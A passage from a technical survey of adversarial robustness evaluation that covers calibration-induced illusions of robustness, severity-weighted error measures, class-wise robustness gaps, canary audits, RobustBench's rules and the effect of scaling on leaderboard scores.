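Poor calibration can also distort measured robust accuracy. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, using a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Attacks on text replace words or characters and use the resulting changes in predicted probability to guide the search. Raina and colleagues divided the classifier's scores by a very small T, which raised its average confidence to 99.98% without changing any label. Replacing words or characters then barely changed the predicted probability, so the attacks had little information to guide them.

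They also showed how an attacker can get around this. The attacker fits a new T on held-out reviews to bring the confidence back to a sensible range, searches for altered reviews on the rescaled classifier, and then uses them on the original. Accuracy under four attacks was:

| Attack | Original classifier | Extreme confidence | Extreme confidence, attacker rescales |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
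| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |

Clean accuracy was 88.96% throughout. Extreme underconfidence had a similar but smaller effect. When the model's confidence was within 0.0001 percentage points of 50%, its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose to 21.0%. Fitting the temperature T to held-out reviews did not undo this increase, but searching for the T that made attacks most effective brought accuracy under attack back down to 17.8%.

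Developers can create the same illusion of robustness by accident. One published adversarial training method scored 56.5% under TextFooler, but only 18.4% once the attacker rescaled the model's scores. Raina and colleagues traced the extreme confidence to a step that normalises gradients during training. Adding that step to ordinary training had the same effect, with accuracy of 47.2% before rescaling and 18.8% after. Training with a high temperature brought a smaller but real gain. After rescaling, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while clean accuracy fell by one point.

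For image classifiers, the DLR loss in AutoAttack guards against this problem. In other tests, rescaling the logits is a check that takes little compute. Temperature can't change a network's true robust accuracy, so if the measured accuracy drops when the attacker uses a different temperature, the first attack was too weak.

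## What does accuracy hide about how serious errors are and where they fall?

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy count every wrong label as one error. Labelling a cat "truck" lowers the score as much as labelling it "dog", and mislabelling 500 pictures of deer lowers it as much as mislabelling 50 pictures from each of the ten classes.

### Label hierarchies and cost matrices

The severity of an error is how far the wrong label is from the right one in meaning, or how serious the consequences of the mistake are. To measure distance in meaning, researchers use a label hierarchy, a tree with the labels at the bottom and broader groups above them. The hierarchical distance between two labels is the height of the lowest group that contains both. iNaturalist-H, a collection of wildlife photographs, has 1,010 species as its labels, arranged in a tree that follows biological classification. Two species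 of the same genus are at distance 1, two species of the same family but different genera are at distance 2, and an animal and a plant are at distance 7.

A cost matrix lists the harm of each confusion instead. Its entry C(j, k) is the cost of giving label k to a picture of class j, and right answers cost nothing. An invented matrix for a car's camera might look like this:

| True label | Answer "car" | Answer "bus" | Answer "pedestrian" |
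|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Bus | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Pedestrian | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose that two models each label 600 of 1,000 attacked pictures correctly but make different errors on the other 400:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and buses confused with each other | 380 | 300 |
| Vehicles labelled "pedestrian" | 15 | 40 |
| Pedestrians labelled "car" or "bus" | 5 | 60 |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% |
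| Average hierarchical distance per picture | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Average cost per picture | 0.96 | 6.50 |

Weighted by severity, model B's errors are almost seven times as bad as model A's. Hierarchical distance makes model B only 19% worse. It places cars and buses at distance 1 from each other and pedestrians at distance 2 from both. A tree gives the same distance whichever class is mistaken for the other, but missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking for a bus. Trees can also assign a small distance to a dangerous confusion. The deadly death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom are at distance 1 because they belong to the same genus.

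A cost matrix avoids both problems, but someone has to choose a value for each way of mistaking one label for another. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so its matrix needs 999,000 such values. Most research on severity therefore uses trees.

### Attacks that aim for serious errors

An ordinary attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, and that label is usually similar to the correct one. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) divides the CIFAR-10 labels into six animals and four vehicles. When 20 steps of PGD fooled an adversarially trained network, 75.56% of the wrong labels were in the right group, compared with about 47% for wrong labels picked at random.

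The average cost of errors under an ordinary attack can therefore be much lower than the cost an attacker could cause. The worst-case cost is:

(1/N) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of C( yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ) )

If every wrong label carries a penalty of 1, this equals one minus robust accuracy. If the penalties differ, the attacker has to look for the most heavily penalized error it can cause within the budget.

Ma and colleagues built such an attack for groups. It runs PGD towards each label outside the picture's own group in turn, and succeeds if any run reaches its target. They also proposed a defence, the hierarchical adversarially robust (HAR) network. One part of it estimates the probability of each group, and a separate part for each group estimates the probability of each label within that group. The network multiplies the two, so a 90% chance of "animal" and a 60% chance of "cat" among animals make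 a 54% chance of "cat". Adversarial training makes each part robust separately. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the results were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Right group under PGD | Accuracy under the group attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.88% | 0.00% | 79.73% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 84.31% | 47.65% | 87.40% | 72.00% |
| TRADES | 79.70% | 48.89% | 88.15% | 79.76% |
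| HAR with adversarial training | 79.80% | 43.82% | 86.38% | 79.52% |
| HAR with TRADES | 77.78% | 46.75% | 86.07% | 81.23% |

The last column gives the share of pictures on which the group attack failed. PGD fools the ordinary network on every picture but leaves about 80% of the labels in the right group. That 80% is little reassurance, because the group attack succeeds on every picture.

With adversarial training, HAR has lower robust accuracy than the single network but resists the group attack 7.5 points better. TRADES without HAR resists the group attack almost as well and has the highest accuracy under PGD in the table. Adding HAR to TRADES improves resistance to the group attack by another 1.5 points but lowers accuracy under PGD by 2.1 points.

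HAR hardly helped on CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of five labels. Under a 200-step group attack, accuracy rose from 24.0% to 24.4% with adversarial training and from 28.8% to 28.9% with TRADES. Ma and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures, so HAR got four more pictures right in the first case and one more in the second, which could easily be chance. Clean accuracy fell by about ten points in both cases.

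Another of their experiments shows that an ordinary attack can badly mislead a developer who cares about severity. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with an added loss penalty for choosing the wrong group. The share of labels in the right group rose from 84.11% to 87.4% under ordinary PGD, but accuracy under the group attack fell from 77.44% to 22.34%.

### Severity in a deeper tree

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, used the seven levels of distance in iNaturalist-H to design three kinds of attack. Each is a form of PGD with a different loss:

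- The lower hierarchical attack considers only wrong labels up to a chosen distance from the right one.
- The greater hierarchical attack considers only wrong labels at or beyond a chosen distance.
- The node-based attack tries to move the picture out of its group at a chosen height, for instance out of its family.

When only successful attacks are counted, the node-based attack caused errors that were on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels more severe than ordinary PGD's. But it succeeded less often, because it had fewer wrong labels to choose from.

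Jeanneret and colleagues also proposed a training method called CHAT, which teaches a network broad groups before narrow ones. At each stage, the groups split into smaller ones, and each new group starts with the weights of the group it came from. The network then trains on attacked pictures with the new labels until it reaches single species. With a ResNet-18 and 50 steps of PGD, the results were:

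| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Average distance of errors under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 31.40% | 12.33% | 3.20 |
| 4/255 | Adversarial with CHAT | 32.84% | 13.36% | 3.06 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 19.65% | 4.31% | 3.71 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial with CHAT | 23.29% | 6.07% | 3.49 |

CHAT raised accuracy and made errors less severe at every budget. Against the three hierarchical attacks, it raised accuracy by 1.45 to 1.91 points on average and reduced the average distance of errors by 0.16 to 0.18.

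The distances in the table mostly reflect errors that the networks made before any attack. At 4/255, the network without CHAT mislabelled 68.60% of the clean pictures and 87.67% of the attacked ones, so about 78% of its errors under attack were errors it also made on the clean pictures. This helps explain why the attack barely changed the average distance, which was 3.21 on clean pictures and 3.20 on attacked ones.

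### When extra errors improve the average

Jeanneret and colleagues averaged severity over errors only, following a measure that Bertinetto and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, found a flaw in it. Suppose that one model makes m errors with a total distance of D. Another makes the same errors plus n milder ones with a total distance of d. The second model is plainly worse, but its average is lower whenever its extra errors are milder than the rest:

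(D + d) / (m + n) < D / m  if  d / n < D / m

For example, a model that makes 100 errors at distance 4 has an average distance of 4. If it makes another 100 errors at distance 1, its average falls to 2.5.

Karthik and colleagues remedy this by averaging over all pictures and counting right answers as zero. With 1,000 pictures, the extra errors in the example then raise the average from 0.4 to 0.5. The choice of average also changed the order of real networks. On clean iNaturalist-H pictures, ordinary training gave 59.62% accuracy and an average distance of 0.96 over all pictures, while a method that spreads part of each training label over related species gave 58.19% and 0.976. Over errors only, the averages are about 2.38 and 2.33, so the second method appears to make less serious mistakes, even though it makes more of them and its total distance is greater.

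CHAT passes this stricter test. Multiplying each average in the CHAT table by the error rate gives the average distance over all attacked pictures, which falls from 2.81 to 2.65 at 4/255 and from 3.55 to 3.28 at 8/255.

The same calculation can change which attack looks more dangerous. Jeanneret and colleagues added the node-based attack to AutoAttack and used the combination on the network trained without CHAT at 4/255. Accuracy was 16.65%, higher than the 12.33% under ordinary PGD, but the errors had an average distance of 4.32. Averaged over all pictures, the distance was 3.60, compared with 2.81 for PGD.

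*Hier-COS* (2025) argues that averaging over all pictures favours models with higher accuracy without adequately capturing severity. For example, a model that errs on 5% of pictures, always at distance 7, averages 0.35. A model that errs on 36%, always at distance 1, averages 0.36 and ranks lower, although it never makes a serious mistake. Publishing the number of errors at each distance would avoid both problems, since readers could then weight the errors to suit their purpose.

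Karthik and colleagues also showed how to make errors less severe without retraining. The classifier chooses the label with the lowest expected distance from the true label, rather than the most probable one. Suppose it gives "frog" a probability of 40%, "ship" 31% and "truck" 29%, and that "ship" and "truck" are at distance 1 from each other and distance 2 from "frog". The expected distance is 1.20 for "frog", 1.09 for "ship" and 1.11 for "truck", so the classifier chooses "ship".

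Karthik and colleagues proved that when the costs are distances in a tree, this rule never changes an answer that has more than 50% probability. With the car camera's cost matrix, the rule can change such an answer. If the probabilities are 95% for "car" and 5% for "pedestrian", the expected cost is 5.00 for answering "car" and 4.75 for answering "pedestrian", so the rule picks "pedestrian". The rule depends on trustworthy probabilities, so an attacker who can manipulate the classifier's confidence could exploit it. Karthik and colleagues tested the rule only on clean pictures.

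### Does adversarial training make errors more serious?

In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network made considerably more severe errors than an ordinary one, even on heavily attacked images. They measured severity by how close the wrong label is to the right one in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and by how many errors stay within the right label's group of five. Both measures gave nearly the same pattern.

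Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results point slightly the other way. Under PGD, 39.06% of the adversarially trained network's errors stayed in the right group, compared with 36.80% of the ordinary network's. On clean images, the shares were 35.57% and 33.71%. On CIFAR-10, however, the ordinary network had the higher share. Both teams used ResNet-50s, but Abreu and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks, while Ma and colleagues mainly tested ℓ∞ attacks. The effect therefore seems to depend on the task and the kind of attack. Because each share is a percentage of errors, a network can also raise it by making additional mild errors.

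Abreu and colleagues then trained a network in two stages. In the first, an attack pushed each picture towards one of the five labels most similar to the true one, and the training label was half the true label and half the target. In the second, the network trained on ordinary pictures. On heavily attacked pictures, this two-stage network made the mildest errors of all their networks. They also tested 19 types of corruption, such as blur. At the highest level of corruption, the two-stage network made the mildest errors on nine types, the adversarially trained network on six and the ordinary network on four. At the lowest level, the ordinary network made the mildest errors on 11 types and the two-stage network on the other eight.

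### Defences and attacks with unequal costs

If only some errors matter, a defence can concentrate on those. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a cost matrix to decide which wrong labels a certificate has to rule out. Suppose the labels are bus, car and pedestrian, and the matrix assigns zero cost to confusing a bus with a car. A picture of a bus then needs a certificate only against "pedestrian", which is easier to achieve than a certificate against every wrong label. For more general costs, the paper defines a robust cost, the total cost of the possible adversarial examples divided by the number of pictures for which some error has a cost.

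*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies the same idea to randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most common label. If that label's majority is large enough, no ℓ2 change below a certain size can alter the result. The method is meant to strengthen protection against costly errors while keeping overall accuracy about the same. A network that gave up some resistance to harmless errors for more protection against costly ones would lose robust accuracy and fall in RobustBench's ranking, even if attacks on it did less damage.

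The threat model can also take severity into account. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) replaces the norm with a measure of threat that depends on the direction of the change and on the WordNet distance between classes. A change towards a distant class counts as a smaller threat, so the attacker can make larger changes in that direction within the same budget. As a result, a network that confuses an English foxhound with a fire engine gets lower robust accuracy than one that confuses it with an Irish wolfhound.

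*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses language models to rate how similar two labels are in meaning. Attacks then target the most and the least similar labels, which gives a best and a worst case for severity. The experiments covered three sources of similarity ratings, three types of vision network and five attacks. With such ratings, researchers could avoid building a tree of labels by hand, but the ratings measure similarity in meaning rather than harm.

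### Which classes lose the most?

An average over the test set can hide a class on which the model nearly always fails. If a CIFAR-10 model has 65% robust accuracy on nine classes and 15% on the tenth, its overall robust accuracy is 60%, the same as a model with 60% on every class.

According to *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to certify robustness class by class, Benz and colleagues were the first to document large differences between classes, and found that robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 points. In 2021, Xu and colleagues called this the robust fairness problem. Adversarial training raises average robustness but can also create severe disparities between classes in both clean and robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues proposed reducing these disparities by adjusting each class's weight and margin during training.

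Croce and colleagues broke down the accuracies of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models by class. Classes with high clean accuracy mostly had high robust accuracy too. The deer class was an exception in the ℓ∞ models, where its robust accuracy was much lower than expected from its clean accuracy, but not in the ℓ2 models. Croce and colleagues suggest that the features networks use to recognise deer may be especially sensitive to ℓ∞ attacks.

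Croce and colleagues summarised the differences between classes with the relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes divided by its mean. It decreased almost linearly with robust accuracy across models, and they concluded that improving robustness reduces disparities between classes. One exception was MART, a training method that puts more weight on pictures the network gets wrong, which had a noticeably higher relative standard deviation than other methods with about the same robust accuracy.

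Part of this trend follows from the formula. If the standard deviation stays at 15 points while the mean rises from 45% to 65%, the relative standard deviation falls from 0.33 to 0.23, although the class accuracies are as spread out as before. The plain standard deviation or the accuracy of the worst class would better show whether the gaps had narrowed.

### Measuring and improving the worst class

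Worst-class accuracy is easy to understand but needs many test images per class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 per class, so a class accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, and the lowest of the noisy estimates for its 100 classes is usually too low. If every class had a true robust accuracy of 30%, the measured worst-class accuracy would be about 18% or 19% on average. For this reason, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the worst class on CIFAR-10 but the worst 10% of classes on CIFAR-100. RobustBench's ImageNet sample has an average of only five images per class, which is far too few for either measure.

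Ordinary adversarial training gives the worst class no special protection because it minimises the average loss over all pictures. A change that raises accuracy by 2 points in nine classes and lowers it by 15 in the tenth still improves the average by 0.3 points. Several methods change this objective:

- *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) trains with class weights instead of treating every class equally.
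- Class-wise Fair Adversarial training (CFA), from 2023, customises the training settings, including the strength of the attack, for each class.
- Worst-class Adversarial Training (WAT), also from 2023, directly reduces the error of the worst class.
- *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) works with the confusion matrix under attack, a table of how often the network mistakes each class for each other one. It derives an upper bound on the worst-class error and adds a penalty on the matrix's spectral norm, a measure of its overall size.

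The confusion matrix also links where errors fall to how serious they are. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* shows that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD attack confuses cats with dogs, birds and deer more often than with cars and trucks. A class with many similar classes can therefore have low robust accuracy even though most of its errors are mild. A training method that raises the accuracy of the worst class may do little to reduce the severity of errors, and vice versa.

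Groups other than classes also matter. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) trained models on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A logistic regression predicted an income above $50,000 more often for men than for women, by 18.95 points. Adversarial training left this gap almost unchanged at 18.48 points. Under attack, the gap grew to 23.85 points with ordinary training but only to 19.18 with adversarial training.

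### The canary audit

Test accuracy also counts every picture equally, including those that are easiest to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) looked for weak spots by planting examples with wrong labels in the training data. They call these examples canaries, a term from research on whether models leak private data.

They first train a reference network on the original data. For each training picture, they take the margin m, which is the correct label's score minus the score of the runner-up, the highest-scoring wrong label. They then estimate the smallest margin an attacker could reach within the budget:

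s = m − ε · ‖∇ₓm‖₁

Here ‖∇ₓm‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes of m with respect to each pixel value. Pictures with low s are likely to be close to the decision boundary. Jung and Szyller took the 500 lowest-scoring pictures, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and replaced each one's label with the runner-up class. They adversarially trained a new ResNet-18 on the changed data.

The new network gave the planted label to 337 of the canaries (67.40%). Jung and Szyller attacked these 337 with PGD, at a budget of 8/255, to bring back the original label, and succeeded on 307 (91.10%). An ordinary attack succeeded on only 36.82% of the test pictures that the same network had labelled correctly.

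The canaries had little effect on robust accuracy on the test set, which rose from 49.43% to 51.31%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.22% to 81.16%. Clean accuracy fell by a similar amount in training runs with two other random seeds.

The rates of 91.10% and 36.82% are not like for like:

| | Ordinary attack | Canary recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pictures | Test set | Training set |
| Selection | All pictures with a correct answer | Pictures near the boundary on which the network learned the planted label |
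| Label before the attack | Right | Wrong |
| Label after a successful attack | Wrong | Right |

A canary still looks like its original class, and most similar pictures in the training set are labelled correctly. The attack therefore pushes the picture back towards an answer that the rest of the training data supports, which ought to be easier than pushing it away from one. Jung and Szyller also chose canaries that a small change was likely to move across the boundary.

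Their control experiment shows how much the selection matters. They matched each canary with a training picture of the same class and a similar value of s, and left that picture's label unchanged. The network still gave the runner-up label to 119 of these 500 pictures (23.80%). The attack restored the correct label on 118 of the 119 (99.16%), with smaller changes than the canaries needed (2.82/255 on average, compared with 3.87/255). The high recovery rate therefore doesn't depend on planting wrong labels. Planting mainly raised the number of pictures the network mislabeled from 119 to 337.

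Firmly learned labels were also harder to undo. In another experiment, Jung and Szyller put ten copies of each canary in the training set instead of one. The share of canaries that took the planted label rose from 25.0% to 60.2%, and recovery fell from 65.60% to 35.88%.

The audit seems to separate defences that have similar robust accuracy, but the order depends on the denominator:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Canaries with the planted label | Recovered, of those | Recovered, of all 500 |
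|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 51.31% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 52.72% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

Adversarial training has the highest recovery rate by Jung and Szyller's measure, and TRADES has by far the lowest. But when the rate is calculated as a share of all 500 canaries, adversarial training has the lowest, just below TRADES. Neither measure shows which network would be easier to fool on new pictures.

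The results for certified defences are easier to interpret because they compare the same quantity on canaries and ordinary pictures. With randomised smoothing, certificates covered ℓ2 changes of up to 0.449 on average for ordinary pictures, but only 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded within a certified distance, but the certificates were much weaker for canaries than the average suggests.

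## How have leaderboard rules shaped which defences are built and compared?

RobustBench gives every ℓ∞ and ℓ2 entry the same test, but it excludes several kinds of defence and does not limit the data or computing power developers use. Both choices affect what a high rank means.

One reason for the exclusions is that, before there was a standard test, researchers who relied on published figures could easily have chosen a bad method to build on. When Croce and Hein retested 49 models without random components, eight lost more than 30 points of robust accuracy. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the median loss was only about 4 points, but the two with the best reported results fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and from 66.9% to 26.93%, moving from first and second place to 17th and 22nd. Seven of the 25 had reported higher robust accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues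 but scored lower than it under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack gave reliable robustness estimates for ordinary networks but not for the excluded kinds of defence, so Croce and colleagues chose reliable evaluation over accepting every defence. They also knew of no defence based solely on zero gradients that had competitive robustness, so excluding that kind made little difference to the leaderboard at the time.

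RobustBench's public model collection, the Model Zoo, has had a clearer benefit because it gives researchers more networks on which to test attacks. In May 2026 Croce and colleagues listed 76 CIFAR-10 networks in it for the ℓ∞ budget alone. Before it existed, researchers usually tried new attacks on just two robust networks per dataset. On one of these, the best three attacks came within 0.07 points of each other, and some attacks may have overfitted to it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) could test automatically chosen combinations of attacks on RobustBench's models.

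The collection also lets researchers look for patterns across many models. Croce and colleagues used it to check whether robust networks leak more information about which pictures were in their training data. Some did, but the leakage depended mainly on the gap between training and test accuracy and was not strongly linked to robust accuracy.

### Defences that adapt to each picture

Some defences run an optimisation loop on each picture before answering, either to clean the picture or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, designed attacks for nine of them. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except those in the second row, which are for 2/255:

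| What the defence does | Reported | Retested | Same network without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer based on differential equations | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects the network's internal values | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Changes the picture to lower confidence in wrong labels | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
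| Makes answers agree across edited copies of the picture | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Cleans the picture with a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Removes what a second network takes for an attack | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure typical of natural pictures | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

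Every reported figure was too high. The 34.5% comes from testing a rebuilt version of the defence with the developers' kind of attack; the developers reported 50%. Four of the defences scored lower than the network they were meant to protect, though three of those gaps are two points or less, which is at most about 20 pictures in most of the tests, since those used 1,000. The generative model in the last row brought the largest real gain, but adversarial training does better and takes a tiny fraction of the running time.

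The figures were inflated partly because the AutoAttack software returns the original picture when an attack fails or the network already mislabels the picture. Several teams had attacked the network without its defence, then tested the defended network on the resulting pictures. The network was already robust without the defence, so most of those pictures were unaltered. The network with differential equations scored 60.9% in this kind of test, but 52.2% when Croce, Gowal and colleagues kept the strongest perturbation for every picture, including those that had failed to fool the undefended network.

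The defence that raises confidence in the predicted label almost never changes that label, so it can't make the network more robust. It only hides the confidence information that most attacks use. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence.

The most effective attack differed among these defences, which supports keeping them off a leaderboard with a fixed test. But Croce, Gowal and colleagues, two of whom also worked on RobustBench, write that its restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models", and they still consider such defences promising. They recommend attacking the complete defence, checking it with attacks that don't use gradients, and comparing it with the same network without the defence.

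### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image to mask any attack, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to a classifier. The process is random and needs many steps, so it doesn't fit RobustBench's rules.

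DiffPure's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% at a perturbation size of 8/255, four points above the best model then on the leaderboard. *DiffAttack* (2023) lowered it to 46.88% with a stronger attack at the same perturbation size. If RobustBench had accepted the original figure, DiffPure would have ranked first with a score more than 23 points too high.

Testing such a defence is difficult because the attacker needs a gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Some evaluators had therefore used approximate gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and averages over repeated random runs. It also notes that AutoAttack's version for randomised models is sometimes weaker on these defences than the standard version.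 *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already found ordinary PGD more effective than AutoAttack.

Researchers now usually report purification results under PGD with averaged gradients. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, uses 200 steps and averages each gradient over 20 runs, for a total of 4,000 gradient calculations per image. Its ℓ2 budget is 1, twice RobustBench's, so its ℓ2 results can't be compared with the leaderboard's. For comparisons with adversarially trained networks, it switches to AutoAttack, citing fairness. But it also cites evidence that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences, so using the same attack on both kinds of defence probably favours purification.

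Purification also involves a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) found that adding more noise made DiffPure more robust but lowered its clean accuracy.

DiffBreak, a different kind of attack, does even more damage by making smooth, large-scale changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that it reduced the robust accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. This result is not comparable with leaderboard scores either, because DiffBreak limits its changes by perceptual similarity instead of an ℓp norm. Talluri adds that defences which take a majority vote over several purified copies also collapsed when evaluators used correct gradients.

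### Randomised models and models that decline to answer

For other randomised defences, researchers report average accuracy over repeated runs. These figures also needed correction, since Croce and Hein found robust accuracy more than ten points lower than reported in seven of nine tests. One model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92%. Randomised smoothing is an exception because it comes with a proof, so its developers can report certified accuracy instead.

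A system that detects attacks and declines to answer fits poorly on the leaderboard, because robust accuracy counts only correct labels. Suppose that under attack one system labels 60 pictures out of 100 correctly, rejects 35 and mislabels 5, while another labels 65 correctly and mislabels 35. The second system has higher robust accuracy even though it mislabels seven times as many pictures. Researchers report detection results as rates of missed attacks and false alarms, as Lorenz and colleagues did, or as a curve of accuracy against the share of pictures rejected.

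The rules kept inflated scores off the leaderboard, which is well documented, but it is much less certain whether they also discouraged people from working on the excluded defences. They did not end research on purification, which has continued into 2026, but its results now come from separate tests and are difficult to compare with those on the leaderboard.

### From 44% to 74%

Among the defences that RobustBench does accept, larger networks and more training pictures have done much to raise scores. These RobustBench entries mark the main steps on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board:

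| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Network | Additional training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Real |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
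| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

The first row is Mądry and colleagues' network. The second is TRADES, which scored nine points higher with the same architecture and data, though at a slightly smaller budget, so better training methods mattered at that stage. The two numbers in a network's name are its depth and width. The number of weights grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so the 2024 leader has seven or eight times as many weights as the 2018 network.

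Since October 2020, the best robust accuracy achieved without additional training images has risen by less than one point, from 57.14% to 58.09%, while the overall record has risen by almost eight. The 58.09% entry ranks 38th, and every model above it used additional real or synthetic images, directly or through a network it was built on. A small ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50%, more than any of the much larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

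### How much would further scaling help?

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of scale directly. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants, and B and E get smaller as the synthetic pictures get closer to real ones. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations. The usual factor for language models is 6. The factor is far larger here because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the picture, and because adversarial training requires extra computation.

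For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the best split between model size (N) and the number of training images (D). With high-quality images, both should grow at about the same rate. By this formula, the 2023 leader was too large and was trained on too few images. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while the 2023 leader had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. Developers could have found this improvement earlier if they had compared models trained with equal computation, but the leaderboard has no column for it.

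The 2024 leader took more than 10²¹ operations to train. Its paper mentions both 300 million synthetic pictures and 500 million training samples because training reused pictures. Three generators each produced 100 million different pictures, and training went through two of these sets 1.5 times and the third twice, for a total of 500 million samples. The number of synthetic samples was a little lower, because one training picture in eight came from CIFAR-10 itself. Those roughly 62 million samples came from only 50,000 real pictures, so the network trained on each real picture about 1,250 times.

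According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, about what the same team estimated for people on attacked pictures. Reaching human level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics processors. This is up to a billion times the computation used for the current leader, so the estimate extrapolates very far beyond existing results. It also assumes perfect synthetic pictures and covers only WideResNets. The estimate is more useful as a sign that scaling this method is a poor route to further large gains than as a forecast of how much computation robustness will require.

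### The same method at ranks 9 and 49

When networks differ in size, data and training time, their ranks are weak evidence of which training method is better. Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss, for example, appears on the main board twice. With 20 million synthetic images it has 67.73% robust accuracy and ranks ninth. Without them, on a slightly deeper network, it has 57.09% and ranks 49th. A better method trained only on CIFAR-10's own images could therefore rank about forty places below the ninth-place entry.

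Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, call this a "crisis of comparability". They compared more than twenty training methods under identical conditions, with one architecture per dataset, 100 passes through the training data, the same optimiser settings, and no extra pictures. They repeated each run with three random seeds and recorded training time and memory use. Most of the methods are forms of fast adversarial training, which saves time by attacking each training picture with a single step instead of many.

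The average results for six methods, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 training time | CIFAR-100 robust | Tiny-ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 s | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 s | 14.41% | 10.20% |
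| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 s | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% | 1,824 s | 26.20% | 18.74% |
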